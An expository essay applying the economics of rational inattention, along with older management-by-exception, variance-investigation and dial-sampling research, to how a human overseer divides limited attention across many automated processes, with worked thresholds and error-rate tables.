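# Rational inattention and the oversight of many automated processes

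## What does it mean for an overseer to be rationally inattentive?

Rational inattention is an economic theory of what people choose to learn when more information is available than they can absorb. Christopher Sims, an American macroeconomist, introduced it around 2000 to explain why households and firms react slowly to public news. The theory also suits the work of an overseer, a person who supervises many automated processes at once. An overseer might work in a refinery control room, watch a ward full of patient monitors, or look after a few dozen software agents. The overseer can let each process run or stop it, but does not have time to examine them all before deciding.

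What does a rationally inattentive overseer ignore, when does that leave a rare but serious failure unexamined, and how do alerts change what the overseer looks at? Managers and engineers had working answers long before economists had a theory. The main one was management by exception, in which supervisors receive reports only of what departs from a set standard. The same questions have recently come up again in computer science. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) treats the supervision of continuously running software agents as a problem of allocating scarce human attention. In that account, a rule for escalation, which determines when an automated system hands a case to a human for a decision, has to weigh the burden of interrupting someone against the risk of an irreversible error.

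### From scarce attention to a unit of measurement

Herbert Simon, who later won the Nobel prize in economics, described the underlying problem in a 1971 essay on how to design organisations. Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload Thoughts from Herb Simon* (2015) reprints long extracts. Simon observed that a world rich in rabbits is poor in lettuce, because rabbits eat lettuce. Information likewise uses up the attention of the people who receive it, so "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention".

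Simon concluded that most of the burden of information falls on the recipient. Forty new gauges on a control panel may be easy to install but take a lot of attention to watch. An information system therefore reduces the load on the rest of an organisation only if it takes in more information than it puts out.

Simon's advice to allocate attention was sound, but he had no unit for measuring how much attention a given report used. Sims (2003), in *Implications of rational inattention*, took one from communications engineering. He assumed that a person's actions can depend on what they observe only through a channel of finite Shannon capacity. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had shown in the 1940s that any communication channel has a maximum rate at which it can carry information, and that the same measure applies whatever the content or medium. Sims (2006), in *Rational Inattention*,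 argues for treating a person as such a channel because most people meet far more information relevant to their decisions than they ever respond to.

### Entropy and mutual information

The measure starts from uncertainty. Suppose the overseer believes, before looking, that a process is failing with probability p. Shannon's entropy puts a number on how unsure that leaves them:

H = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

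With base-2 logarithms, the unit of uncertainty is the bit. A process that fails half the time carries 1 bit of uncertainty, the same as a coin toss, while one that fails once in 1,000 times carries about 0.011 bits. Learning of a rare failure would be very surprising and convey about 10 bits, but it happens only once in 1,000 times, so it adds 0.010 bits to the average. Learning that all is well happens nearly every time but conveys almost nothing, so it adds only another 0.001 bits. Economists often use natural logarithms instead, which give the unit as nats. One bit is about 0.69 nats, so the process that rarely fails carries roughly 0.008 nats.

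Mutual information is the average reduction in uncertainty about one thing from observing another. It equals the entropy before the observation minus the average entropy that remains afterwards. Suppose a warning light is right 90 percent of the time, whether or not the process is failing. For the coin-toss process, the light reduces uncertainty from 1 bit to 0.47, so an overseer who reads it absorbs 0.53 bits. For the process that fails once in 1,000, the same light conveys about 0.0025 bits. Even a red light raises the chance of a failure only from 0.1 percent to 0.9 percent.

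*Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices* (Matějka and McKay, 2015) gives a more concrete interpretation. If a person learns by asking well-chosen yes-or-no questions, the average number of questions they need is proportional to the mutual information. For example, 1,000 independent processes that each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing carry 11.4 bits of information in total. An overseer who can ask anything, including "is any process in this half of the plant failing?", could identify every failure with about 12 questions on average, while one who must open each process separately needs 1,000. Mutual information therefore describes the work of a person who can get information in any form they choose, and it understates the work of a person who can't.

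The theory also leaves out some kinds of learning. Sims distinguishes information that is freely available, and goes unused only because people cannot process it all, from information that somebody has to produce. A drug company's clinical trial and a glance outside to check for rain might each settle an even-odds question and so yield 1 bit, but counting bits does not help in choosing between them. For an overseer, the theory covers reading the log already on the screen but not shutting down a pump to inspect its bearings, which is an ordinary expense.

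Entropy doesn't depend on how much harm a failure would do. If a jammed label printer and a cracked pressure vessel are equally likely, finding out whether the printer has jammed provides as many bits as finding out whether the vessel has cracked. The difference in harm matters only when the overseer decides what is worth knowing.

### A budget or a price

*Rational Inattention*, a review of the field by Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt (2021), divides a rationally inattentive decision into three steps. The overseer first chooses what to learn, already knowing how they will use it. Then a signal arrives, and they use attention to absorb it and revise their beliefs. Finally, they choose whatever action looks best given those beliefs. Caplin (2016), in *Measuring and Modeling Attention*, describes the decision maker as both the producer and the consumer of information, which fits someone scanning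 a wall of screens to decide which valve to close. Because the overseer chooses what to learn before the signal arrives, they accept a certain rate of error before any particular error happens, so a missed failure does not by itself prove that they looked in the wrong place.

Economists write the limit on learning in two ways. Sims gave the decision maker a fixed attention capacity, κ, the most information they can absorb in a given period:

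choose what to learn so as to maximise expected payoff, subject to mutual information ≤ κ

With κ at 5 bits an hour, an overseer of the 1,000 processes above (reading p as the chance of failure in any hour) must leave more than half of the 11.4 bits unresolved. Most later work drops the ceiling and charges a price of attention, λ, the loss the overseer would accept to avoid absorbing one more unit:

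choose what to learn so as to maximise expected payoff − λ × mutual information

If λ is $2 per bit, certainty about the coin-toss process costs $2 of attention, and certainty about the rare failure costs just over 2 cents. Whether even 2 cents is worth paying depends on the loss at stake and on how often checking would change what the overseer does.

The two versions are equivalent for a single, unchanging problem. Maćkowiak and colleagues point out that a fixed capacity κ implies a value of λ, equal to what the overseer would gain from one more unit of capacity, and that the overseer behaves identically under either. The versions differ when circumstances change. Matějka and McKay show that multiplying every loss by ten has the same effect as cutting λ to a tenth, so the overseer devotes more attention overall. Under a fixed κ, the overseer's attention doesn't change, because it was already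 at the limit and every process has become more important in the same proportion.

The choice between a constant price per unit of attention and a fixed budget matters just as much when one process runs into trouble. Under a fixed budget, watching that process more closely means watching others less, whereas under a constant price it doesn't, as long as the processes are unrelated. Maćkowiak and colleagues cite a model of financial contagion by Mondria and Quintana-Domeque in which investors shift their attention from a healthy market to a distressed one, which harms the healthy market. With a constant price, the link between the two markets would vanish. An overseer in an emergency looks more like those investors. Over a whole shift, the truth probably lies between the two versions, since fatigue makes each additional unit of attention harder to supply than the last.

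Describing capacity with a single number is a simplification. Loewenstein and Wojtowicz (2023), in *The Economics of Attention*, conclude from psychological research that attention has separate limits at different stages of processing. They describe a 1957 experiment by Fairbanks, Guttman and Miron in which people who heard two passages of prose at once, one in each ear, could follow only one of them, but had little trouble with a single passage played at double speed. The number of streams limited them more than the total rate of information. This is a problem for a theory of people who watch many streams, and it suggests that κ, measured on one busy display, would overstate what the same person can take in from eight quiet ones. Loewenstein and Wojtowicz still think a single resource is a reasonable simplification for most economic questions.

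### Choosing which mistakes to make

Economists modelled costly information long before Sims, but in most of their models the modeller decides what a person can learn. In some, the person either pays a fixed fee to learn everything or learns nothing. In others, they receive a signal with a given amount of noise. In the theory of rational inattention, the person designs the signal. *Random Discrete Adjustment* (2017) defines this signal as the most valuable one for the decision they face, among all possible signals that carry no more information than it does. Sims insists that people choose the nature of their uncertainty as well as its quantity.

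Two kinds of error describe the nature of an overseer's uncertainty. A miss is a failure that nobody flags or catches. A false alarm is a flag or an intervention on a process that was working. Suppose again that the process fails half the time, and that an uncaught failure causes a loss of L = 50, while stepping in causes a loss of c whether or not it was needed. The table compares three ways of watching this process, each using 0.61 bits. The last two columns give the average loss beyond what a perfectly informed overseer would suffer.

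| Way of watching | Failures missed | Working processes flagged | Extra loss if c = 10 | Extra loss if c = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag anything doubtful | none | 1 in 5 | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| Flag only clear failures | 1 in 5 | none | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| Err equally both ways | 7.7% | 7.7% | 1.9 | 1.9 |

The amount of attention is constant down the table, and yet the loss varies by a factor of four. Where stepping in is cheap, the overseer does best to tolerate false alarms; where it is nearly as expensive as the failure, they do best to tolerate misses. A model with a fixed signal would hold the overseer to one row and could not predict the switch. (None of the rows is quite the best that 0.61 bits can buy. In the solution that Matějka and McKay derive, an overseer who sometimes intervenes and sometimes does not will make at least a few errors of both kinds.)

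An overseer who is free to choose any signal wants only enough detail to decide what to do. Two different signals that lead to the same action are wasteful, because the overseer has spent attention distinguishing things they will treat alike. An overseer with two options therefore needs only two signals, in effect "let it run" and "step in". Maćkowiak and colleagues make the same point with an employer deciding whether to hire an applicant. The employer learns whether the applicant is good enough, not how good, and seldom errs about outstanding or hopeless applicants but often misjudges those near the line. An overseer who acts this way may know very little about the processes they oversee and still do the job well.

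### Could anyone actually solve this problem?

Maćkowiak and colleagues treat the model as an "as if" benchmark and do not suppose that people carry out the optimisation. They are answering an objection they raise themselves, that finding the best of all possible signals is harder than most of the decisions it is meant to help with, and that someone short of attention would have to do it. Somebody who repeatedly faces the same kind of decision can work out a good way of looking once and then reuse it with little effort, or can arrive at one through experience. For example, a personnel manager who reads hundreds of CVs a day knows which lines to check.

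Software developers who supervise AI agents seem to settle into routines of this sort. In a study of such developers, *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), participants took an agent's plan as a proxy for its workings and its test results as a proxy for correct code, and mostly skimmed. The study describes this as good-enough supervision and attributes it to bounded rationality, Simon's term for the limits on knowledge, time and computing power within which people have to decide. This evidence is compatible with the "as if" reading but does not establish it, because observing a shortcut does not reveal whether it is close to the best available or merely comfortable. The theory makes the stronger claim that the shortcut will shift in the right direction when the stakes or the odds change.

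Maćkowiak and colleagues also say that the benchmark fits badly in new situations and in quick decisions that a person makes only once. Drivers know where to look for road signs, but if the car in front bursts a tyre and spins, they are unlikely to pick out the most useful facts at once. The benchmark therefore fits badly in the sudden emergencies that many overseers are employed to handle.

Rare failures weaken the defence in a less obvious way. The overseer decides whether to look every shift, but the event that would show the habit to be a bad one hardly ever occurs. If a process has a one in 1,000 chance of failing per shift, an overseer who never checks it has a 78 percent chance of getting through 250 shifts without a failure. They will have come to believe from experience that not looking is safe, whether a failure would have cost a hundred dollars or a hundred million.

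## How did managers and engineers ration supervision before this theory?

### The exception principle

Frederick Winslow Taylor, the American engineer who made factory management a subject of study, thought the managers of his day read too much. In *Shop Management* (1911), he described the head of a big firm, "swamped at his desk" by letters and reports, who initials each one because he believes this keeps him in touch with the business.

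Under the exception principle in Taylor's *Shop Management*, the manager receives only condensed reports that compare results with past averages or set standards. An assistant reads all of these reports first and points out the exceptions. The manager can then review the whole business in a few minutes and spend the time saved on broad policy and on judging the character and fitness of the important people under him. This arrangement meets Simon's later test for an information system, because the assistant takes in far more information than he passes on.

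Textbooks later turned the principle into management by exception. Managers set a standard for each activity, measure the results, and report upwards only the deviations that exceed a tolerance. Taylor wanted to hear of especially good exceptions as well as especially bad ones, but the textbook version concentrates on large adverse deviations. It can therefore miss problems that look like savings, such as a maintenance department that comes in 30 percent under budget because it has stopped doing maintenance.

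Which variances get investigated then depends on the tolerance. Koehler reports in *An Evaluation of Conventional and Statistical Methods of Accounting Variance Control* that accountants usually expressed the tolerance as a percentage of standard cost, commonly 10 percent, and chose it by intuition, judgment and experience.

### What an investigation is worth

Accountants call the gap between actual and standard cost a variance. Some variances are due to chance, and others have a cause that a manager could find and fix, such as a worn machine. In the 1920s, Walter Shewhart of Bell Telephone Laboratories gave factories a way to tell the two apart. On his control charts, engineers plot results over time between two limits, usually three standard deviations either side of the average. Results from a stable process fall inside these limits about 99.7 percent of the time. Hoang and Quick (1993),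 in *A Study of the Establishment of Cost and Schedule Variance Thresholds*, explain that narrow limits send people to investigate chance fluctuations, while wide ones let real faults pass.

A control chart shows how unusual a result is, but an unusual result may not be worth anyone's time. Richard Duvall, in *Rules for Investigating Cost Variances* (1967), objected that the existing procedures left out both the cost of an investigation and the benefit of correcting what it finds, and he added both to the decision. Schick and Maybell (1968), in *When Budget Variances Warrant Investigation by Engineering Project Management*, offered project managers a similar calculation. Thomas Dyckman's model of 1969 had the manager revise the probability of a fault as each new report arrived, and Kaplan (1975), in *Significance and Investigation of Cost Variances*, surveyed and extended the field. The core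 of the approach is a single comparison:

investigate if (probability of a fault, given the variance) × (saving from correcting it) > cost of investigating

Suppose a department has a standard cost of $10,000 a week. When all is well, its weekly costs average that amount, with a standard deviation of $400. A fault raises the average to $11,000. Before seeing the week's figure, the manager puts the probability of a fault at 5 percent. An investigation costs $300, and correcting a fault saves $2,000, so investigating pays once the probability of a fault passes 15 percent. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives these results:

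| Overrun this week | Probability of a fault | Expected saving | Worth $300? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | $100 | no |
| 6% | 9% | $179 | no |
| 8% | 26% | $511 | yes |
| 10% | 55% | $1,090 | yes |

The best tolerance here is 6.9 percent. A manager who followed the customary 10 percent rule would ignore the 8 percent overrun and miss half the weeks in which a fault was present. If correcting the fault saved $20,000, the best tolerance would fall to 3 percent, so no single percentage suits both cheap and expensive faults. One overrun of 6 percent does not justify an investigation, but two in a row do, because together they raise the probability of a lasting fault to just over 15 percent.

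The method's weakness is that it relies on information the manager may not have. Hoang and Quick point out that the starting probability is hard to establish and that managers differ in their attitudes to risk. They also interviewed people who set or worked with these tolerances on large American defense contracts, and found none of the formal models in use. Staff relied on experience and judgment, or copied the figures from earlier contracts. Hoang and Quick suspect that most had never heard of the models, and official guidance offered no method either. Their few interviews are weak evidence about defense contracting as a whole. Ignorance of the models may not be the only reason they went unused, since managers judged on keeping to budget have some reason to like a crude rule.

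### Passing up only the hard problems

In variance investigation, a supervisor decides what deserves a closer look. Workers can also make that choice by asking for help when they need it. *Hierarchies and the Organization of Knowledge in Production* (Garicano, 2000) builds an economic model of firms on this idea. Production workers learn to handle the most common or easiest problems, because they use that knowledge most often. They pass everything else to specialised problem solvers, who learn to handle the rarer or harder problems without spending time on routine cases.

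A simplified version shows how this rations the specialist's time. Say each worker meets one problem a day and can solve a share s of them, and each question takes up a fraction h of the specialist's day. The number of workers one specialist can support is then

n = 1 / (h × (1 − s))

If a question takes a tenth of a day and workers solve 80 percent of their problems, one specialist can support 50 workers. Training the workers to solve 90 percent doubles that to 100. Making questions quicker to ask and answer also increases the number, but it gives the firm less reason to train workers, because referring a problem upwards takes less time. Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg (2014), in *Knowledge-based Hierarchies*, review applications of such models to wage inequality, firm growth and international trade, and judge that early empirical work has supported many of the models' main implications.

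The model works as a system of supervision only if workers know when they are stuck. In the model, a worker either knows the answer or recognises that they don't. A worker who confidently applies the wrong solution asks no questions, so the specialist has no reason to intervene. Likewise, a controller with a faulty temperature sensor will not raise an alarm if the false reading looks normal.

### How often to look at a dial

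Operators in cockpits and control rooms could not always wait for someone to report a problem, so they had to keep checking their instruments. Engineers wanted to know how many instruments one person could watch. John Senders, an American psychologist, began experiments on this in 1954 and published a theory in 1964. *An Investigation of the Visual Sampling Behaviour of Human Observers* (Senders, Elkind and colleagues, 1966) set out the theory in full.

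The theory takes its central result from Shannon. If a signal contains no fluctuation faster than W cycles per second (its bandwidth), then 2W evenly spaced readings per second are enough to reconstruct it. An ideal observer therefore looks at a dial 2W times a second. Each look lasts longer if the observer has to read the dial more precisely:

seconds per look = K × log₂(A/E) + C

Here A is the typical size of the signal's swings, E is the permitted reading error, K is the time the observer needs per bit, and C is the time needed to move the eyes. Multiplying by 2W gives the share of the observer's time that the dial takes up. For example, if K is 0.2 seconds, a value that Senders and colleagues thought reasonable, and C is 0.1 seconds, a dial that must be read to one part in eight supplies 3 bits per look and each look takes 0.7 seconds. If the dial's bandwidth is 0.2 cycles per second,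 it needs 0.4 looks per second and takes up 28 percent of the observer's time, so one person can watch at most three such dials.

Senders was measuring attention in bits and treating it as a limited capacity almost forty years before Sims's 2003 paper. Unlike Sims's decision-maker, Senders's observer doesn't choose how to divide attention. The speed of the signal and the required precision determine how much each dial gets, regardless of the harm a missed reading would do.

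In the 1954 experiment, five people watched four dials and pressed a switch when a pointer passed a limit, while a camera filmed their eyes. After 30 hours of training, the rate at which they looked at a dial rose almost linearly with its bandwidth, by about 2.4 looks for each extra cycle, against a predicted 2. The 1964 experiment used six dials, including two very slow ones, and the fit was worse, with a slope of 1.34. People looked at the fastest dial about 0.82 times a second, against a predicted 0.96, and at the slowest 0.22 times a second, against a predicted 0.06. These figures include an allowance for repeated looks at the same dial, which the camera could not separate. Senders and colleagues suggest that people check slow dials more often than predicted because they forget the reading, which adds to the uncertainty caused by the dial's movement.

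The observers also made little use of the connections between dials. Senders and colleagues made one signal follow another with a correlation of 0.9, so a reading of either dial was enough to predict most of what the other would show. But observers spent only about 7 percent less time on the pair than the experimenters would have expected for two unrelated signals, and only one of the five noticed the link.

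The most important finding for rare failures came by accident. The fastest dial was dead throughout one session, and nobody noticed until the recording was over. The observer looked at it 20 times in the first minute, 12 times in the second, 5 times in the fourth and not at all in the tenth. This is one person in one filmed session, but it fits what psychologists know about how unrewarded habits fade. Moray (1980), in *Human Information Processing and Supervisory Control*, warned that operators may come to treat very infrequent events as if they never happened, and then stop checking their sources altogether. This is compatible with over-watching slow dials, because a slow pointer still moves now and then, which gives the observer a reason to look again.

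### Adding the cost of a miss

Most operators want to know whether a signal is still within its limits and don't need to reconstruct it. Senders and colleagues call this check-reading. The last reading matters a great deal here, because an operator needs to look again soon at a pointer near the limit but can safely leave one in the middle of its range for later.

Jerome Elkind, one of the co-authors, worked out how long the observer should wait before looking again. Suppose the signal varies around zero with standard deviation σ, and the last reading was Y. After a time t, the best forecast is ρY, where ρ is the correlation between readings t apart, and the standard deviation around that forecast is σ√(1 − ρ²). As t grows, ρ falls towards zero, so the forecast returns to the average and the uncertainty widens. The observer looks again when the chance that the signal is over the limit reaches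 a tolerated level. If the limit is 2σ, the tolerated chance is 1 percent and the correlation halves every seven minutes, the observer can wait nearly seven minutes after a reading of zero, but only about 80 seconds after a reading halfway to the limit.

Jaime Carbonell's 1966 model also accounted for what was at stake with each instrument. As Eisma, Cabrall and de Winter (2018) describe it in *Visual Sampling Processes Revisited*, the instruments form a queue for the observer's eyes, and each look at one postpones a look at the others. An instrument's risk is the cost of exceeding its limit multiplied by the probability that it will do so, which grows from the time of the last look. The observer should always look next at the instrument with the highest risk. A gauge with a 1 percent chance of a $10,000 loss therefore comes before one with a 20 percent chance of a $200 loss.

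Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, asked how long a supervisor should wait between looks when each look carries a penalty. In *On How Often the Supervisor Should Sample*, Sheridan (1970) assumed that the supervisor resets the controls after every look, using the best information available. Waiting longer spreads the penalty over more time but leaves the supervisor relying on older information, and the best interval balances these two effects.

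For example, let a fresh reading be worth $1 a minute, with the value decaying by a factor of e (about 2.7) every ten minutes, and let each look cost $2. Averaged over a wait of T minutes, the net gain per minute is

[10 × (1 − e^(−T/10)) − 2] / T

The best wait between looks is just over 8 minutes, which yields 44 cents a minute. Looking every 2 minutes loses money, while looking every 20 minutes still yields 33 cents a minute, so in this case it is better to wait too long than to look too often. If a look cost only 50 cents, the best wait would be about 3.6 minutes. Moray points out that the cost of a look need not be money. For someone watching several processes, it can be the chance of missing something in another process, which is close to what economists now call the price of attention.

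Sheridan and Rouse (1972), in *Supervisory sampling and control*, tested people against this kind of optimum. Participants had to predict a randomly varying signal, choosing how far ahead to predict before taking another sample. Their score combined the average penalty for sampling with the squared error of their predictions. They departed from the best strategy in consistent ways, particularly by avoiding long intervals even when those were best. According to Moray, they also used less information than they should have. Sheridan and Rouse then worked backwards to find the signal and penalties for which each person's behavior would have been nearest to optimal. This method measures the departures, but it cannot show whether a person misjudged the signal or disliked going a long time without looking.

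Senders's six-dial experiment was not closely replicated for half a century. Eisma and colleagues then showed 86 students seven 90-second videos of six moving dials with the same bandwidths as Senders's, and recorded their eye movements 2,000 times a second. Looking rates rose with bandwidth almost exactly as they had in Senders's experiment, although these participants had practised for only 20 seconds. That counts against the idea that people must first learn how fast each signal moves. The recordings suggest that people simply respond to what the pointers are doing at the moment. Participants were two to three times as likely to look at a dial when its pointer was near the limit as when it was 45 degrees away, and fast movement drew their gaze whether the pointer was approaching the limit or leaving it. Presumably they noticed some of this in their peripheral vision.

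Bandwidth affected how often people looked at a dial more than twice as much when the fast dials were in the middle of the display as when they were at its outer edges. So even the effort of moving the eyes discourages looking.

Participants caught only about half of the limit crossings. On the slowest dial they caught 31 percent, even though they looked at it far more often than the once every 17 seconds that the sampling theorem requires. Looking every 17 seconds is enough to reconstruct the signal afterwards, but a press counted only if it came within half a second of the crossing, so an observer can follow a slow signal well and still respond too late.

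Neither Senders nor Eisma and colleagues made any dial more important than the others, so their experiments did not test whether people watch most closely where a miss would matter most. Eisma and colleagues cite three experiments by Michael Fleetwood, with five participants each, in which the points at stake affected how long people looked.

### Failures within the tolerance

Under management by exception, whoever sets the tolerance must decide in advance what to measure and how far it may deviate, and so must already know what a failure looks like. A failure that stays within the tolerance goes unreported however long it lasts. Under a 10 percent rule, a department with a standard cost of $10,000 a week could overspend by 9 percent every week, or $46,800 a year, without appearing in an exception report. Koehler also objected that large variances can offset one another in a summary report,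 so that a serious overrun in one workshop and a saving in another look like an ordinary month.

Statisticians partly remedied the problem of slow drift with the cumulative sum chart, which adds up deviations instead of judging each one separately. If the average of a process shifts by half a standard deviation, a control chart with the usual limits takes 155 samples on average to register a point outside them. After 40 samples, the same shift has added 20 standard deviations to the cumulative total, while chance alone would typically move it by about 6. The difficulty, Hoang and Quick note, is that the user has to choose the chart's settings, for instance by specifying the size of shift that matters. The chart therefore still depends on someone's idea of what might go wrong.

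Charts can't reveal a problem in a quantity that nobody records. A pump can deliver the wrong chemical at the right pressure and temperature, and every report on it will be normal. Tolerances also go out of date. Hoang and Quick observe that there is no clear sign when a limit based on judgment has stopped being valid, and that defense managers often leave a program before it ends. Their successors inherit the limit without the reasons for it. A manager who hears nothing also can't tell whether the process is healthy or the gauge is broken. Modern alarm systems have the same problem.

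The cost-benefit rule for investigating variances does not close the gap, because it needs an estimate of the failure probability, p, which managers usually take from past records. If those records contain only the failures that exceeded the tolerance, the estimate will be too low. A low estimate justifies a wide tolerance, which keeps more failures out of the records. To find out how often failures go unrecorded, someone has to examine a few processes that have given no cause for concern.

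## When is it rational not to look at a process at all?

Checking a process that has given no cause for concern uses attention the overseer could have saved. Under rational inattention, four numbers determine whether the check is worthwhile: the probability of failure p, the loss from a failure L, the loss from intervening c, and the loss per unit of attention λ. The problem has an exact solution for a single process with two options.

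Letting the process run costs nothing if it works and L if it fails, while stepping in costs c either way. Suppose c is $1 and L is $100 (figures invented for illustration). An overseer who could not look at the process would compare c with p × L, where p is the probability of failure. They would let the process run if it fails less than once in 100 times and step in otherwise.

### The logit rule

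Matějka and McKay proved that when each unit of mutual information has the same price, the best strategy always follows a version of the logit formula, which economists commonly use to describe choices among a few options:

chance of choosing action i = Pᵢ e^(vᵢ/λ) / Σⱼ Pⱼ e^(vⱼ/λ)

Here vᵢ is the value of action i in the actual state of the world, λ is the payoff given up per nat of information, and Pᵢ is the probability that the person chooses action i, averaged across all possible states. The formula combines the person's general leaning towards each action with that action's value in the actual state.

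For the overseer, let q be the overall share of occasions on which they step in. The rule then reduces to two statements about odds:

odds of stepping in, if the process is failing = q/(1 − q) × e^((L − c)/λ)

odds of stepping in, if the process is working = q/(1 − q) × e^(−c/λ)

Suppose λ is $20 per nat, or about $14 per bit. Attention then multiplies the overseer's usual odds of stepping in by 141 when the process is failing and by 0.95 when it is working. If λ were $1,000 per nat, the multipliers would be 1.10 and 0.999, so the overseer would be almost as likely to step in when the process is working as when it is failing.

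If the usual odds are zero, the multiplier has no effect, however large it is. An overseer with q = 0 never steps in, whatever they learn, so they have no reason to look.

### Deriving the threshold

The overseer's value of q has to be consistent with what they do in each state. They step in with one probability when the process is failing and another when it is working, and the average of the two, weighted by p and 1 − p, must equal q. Writing that out with the logit rule and dividing both sides by q gives

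p / [q + (1 − q)e^(−(L − c)/λ)] + (1 − p) / [q + (1 − q)e^(c/λ)] = 1

As q shrinks towards zero, the left-hand side approaches p e^((L − c)/λ) + (1 − p) e^(−c/λ). If this is greater than 1, the overseer gains by stepping in at least occasionally. If it is 1 or less, the best q is zero. Setting it equal to 1 and solving for p gives the inattention threshold, the failure probability below which the overseer does best to let the process run without looking:

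p* = (e^(c/λ) − 1) / (e^(L/λ) − 1)

A similar calculation gives a second, higher threshold, (1 − e^(−c/λ)) / (1 − e^(−L/λ)), above which the overseer does best to step in without looking. Looking is worthwhile only between the two thresholds.

| Price of attention per nat | Let it run unseen if failures are rarer than | Step in unseen if failures are more common than |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | 1 in 171 | 1 in 64 |
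| $20 | 1 in 2,875 | 1 in 20 |
| $10 | 1 in 209,000 | 1 in 11 |

As attention takes more effort, both thresholds move towards 1 in 100, the point at which someone who cannot look switches actions. Maćkowiak and colleagues find the same pattern for an employer, who accepts an applicant unseen if the applicant's group looks good enough in advance and rejects the applicant unseen if the group looks bad enough.

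### How much the overseer misses

Between the thresholds, the equation for q has the solution

q = p / (1 − e^(−c/λ)) − (1 − p) / (e^((L − c)/λ) − 1)

Substituting this into the logit rule gives the error rates, which the table shows for λ = $20. The fourth column sums the costs of uncaught failures, interventions and attention.

| Failure probability | Failures missed | Working processes stopped | Average total cost | Average cost without looking |
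|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 3% | 19% | 52 cents | $1.00 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 34% | 1.3% | 9.2 cents | 10 cents |
| 1 in 2,000 | 69% | 0.3% | 4.9 cents | 5 cents |
| 1 in 5,000 | 100% | none | 2 cents | 2 cents |

The overseer watches less and less carefully as p approaches the threshold. Well before p reaches it, they are choosing to miss most failures.

The reason is that the overseer looks only until the process seems safe enough to leave or risky enough to stop, and those two thresholds do not depend on the overseer's initial estimate of the risk. Maćkowiak and colleagues list it as a general feature of the theory that the beliefs a person ends up with often stay the same when their starting beliefs change slightly. In this example, the processes left running have a 1 in 2,875 chance of failing, which is exactly p*. An overseer who starts at 1 in 1,000 needs to cut the risk only to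 about a third, so they can miss about a third of the failures. One who starts at 1 in 100 must cut the risk by much more, so they must catch nearly all of them.

The processes that the overseer stops have a 4.9 percent chance of failing, so about 95 of every 100 interventions are false alarms. Stopping these processes is still rational, because an intervention does only a hundredth as much harm as a failure, and becoming surer would take more attention than it is worth.

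This result depends on partial looks. At a failure probability of 1 in 100, becoming certain about the process would take 0.056 nats and cost $1.12, more than the $1 the overseer expects to lose by not looking, so an overseer who could buy only certainty would never look. The best partial look costs 29 cents and cuts the total nearly in half.

All this depends on p, the overseer's own estimate, which may be wrong. The theory still applies to someone with mistaken beliefs, but Maćkowiak and colleagues point out that the mistake can do more harm than usual because it also distorts what the person pays attention to. Suppose a process fails once in 100 times but the overseer believes the figure is 1 in 3,000. They will not examine it, and will lose an average of $1 each time instead of 52 cents.

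### A reason to look that has nothing to do with failure

Matějka and McKay also show that adding an option can make a person look when they otherwise would not. In their example, someone chooses between a safe payoff of 1/2 and a gamble that pays either 0 or 1. If they are confident enough that the gamble will pay 0, they take the safe payoff without learning anything. Adding a third option that wins or loses a large sum depending on the same unknown fact makes that fact worth investigating, and they will sometimes discover that the original gamble is a good one. The new option therefore makes an existing option more likely to be chosen, which can't happen in standard models where people choose according to fixed tastes plus random noise.

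The same can happen with the overseer's process, which they ignore when the chance of failure is 1 in 5,000. Suppose they can also run it at double speed, which earns an extra $5 if the process is sound and costs $10,000 if it is failing. At λ = $20, the overseer would watch closely enough to catch almost every failure and would then stop the process, which they never did before. Few managers would introduce a $10,000 risk just to keep someone alert, but the example suggests that people may notice rare faults more often in equipment they have another reason to study, such as a machine they are trying to tune.

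### Why a larger loss changes the threshold so much

With λ at $20, doubling the failure loss from $100 to $200 lowers p* from 1 in 2,875 to about 1 in 430,000, a factor of 150. The threshold falls exponentially as the loss grows because pricing attention by mutual information makes it very cheap to watch for rare events. For small p, the entropy of the process is roughly p × (1 + log(1/p)) nats, and the expected saving from catching failures is p × (L − c). Both the price of knowing and the benefit contain the factor p, so the ratio of price to benefit rises only logarithmically as failures become rarer.

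Csaba (2021), in *Attention Elasticities and Invariant Information Costs*, shows how rigid this response is. When the overseer follows their best strategy, the processes they stop are e^((L − c)/λ) times as likely to be failing as the ones they leave alone, the same factor of 141 as before. Each further $20 of loss multiplies this factor by e, or about 2.7, whether the loss was originally $1 or $1 million. Csaba considers this a strong restriction on behavior and proposes a wider family of information costs under which people can respond more or less sharply to the stakes.

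Many real inspections have a different kind of cost. Suppose a complete look costs a fixed amount k, whatever it reveals. Letting the process run unseen costs pL on average, while looking costs k + pc, because the overseer then steps in only when there is a failure. The two are equal at

p* = k / (L − c)

This is the cost-benefit rule that accountants developed in the 1960s for investigating variances, with L − c as the saving from correcting a fault. To compare it with the exponential formula, we can set k at 3.4 cents, so that both give the same threshold when the loss is $100.

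| Failure loss | Threshold if mutual information has a constant price | Threshold if a look has a fixed cost |
|---|---|---|
| $50 | 1 in 218 | 1 in 1,400 |
| $100 | 1 in 2,875 | 1 in 2,875 |
| $200 | 1 in 430,000 | 1 in 5,800 |
| $400 | 1 in 9.5 billion | 1 in 11,600 |

The two columns lead to opposite conclusions about disasters. In the middle column, a failure that causes a large enough loss gets some attention, in practice no matter how rare it is. In the right-hand column, a failure that is ten times rarer must cause about ten times the loss to be worth checking for. Anyone who uses rational inattention to argue that overseers will or won't neglect catastrophic risks therefore has to defend a view about how to measure the attention that checking requires.

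### Reading information and producing it

In *The Cost of Information*, Pomatto, Strack and Tamuz (2019) propose a measure of the cost of producing information, which Sims's theory leaves out. They accept mutual information as a measure of the effort of reading a newspaper, but argue that it gives implausible answers for the newspaper's cost of finding out what to print.

Their alternative starts from constant marginal costs. Two independent observations cost the sum of their separate costs, so surveying 100 customers costs ten times as much as surveying 10. An experiment that yields a result only half the time costs half as much as one that always does. With two more technical conditions, these assumptions determine the formula apart from a set of coefficients. For a process that is either failing or working, it is

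cost = β₁ × D(failing, working) + β₂ × D(working, failing)

D(failing, working) is the average strength of the evidence for failure in the observations that a failing process produces. The strength of each observation is the logarithm of how many times more likely a failing process is to produce it than a working one. D(working, failing) is the same with the roles reversed. The coefficients β₁ and β₂ are larger when the states are harder to tell apart. Pomatto and colleagues call the formula the log-likelihood ratio cost because it adds up log-likelihood ratios.

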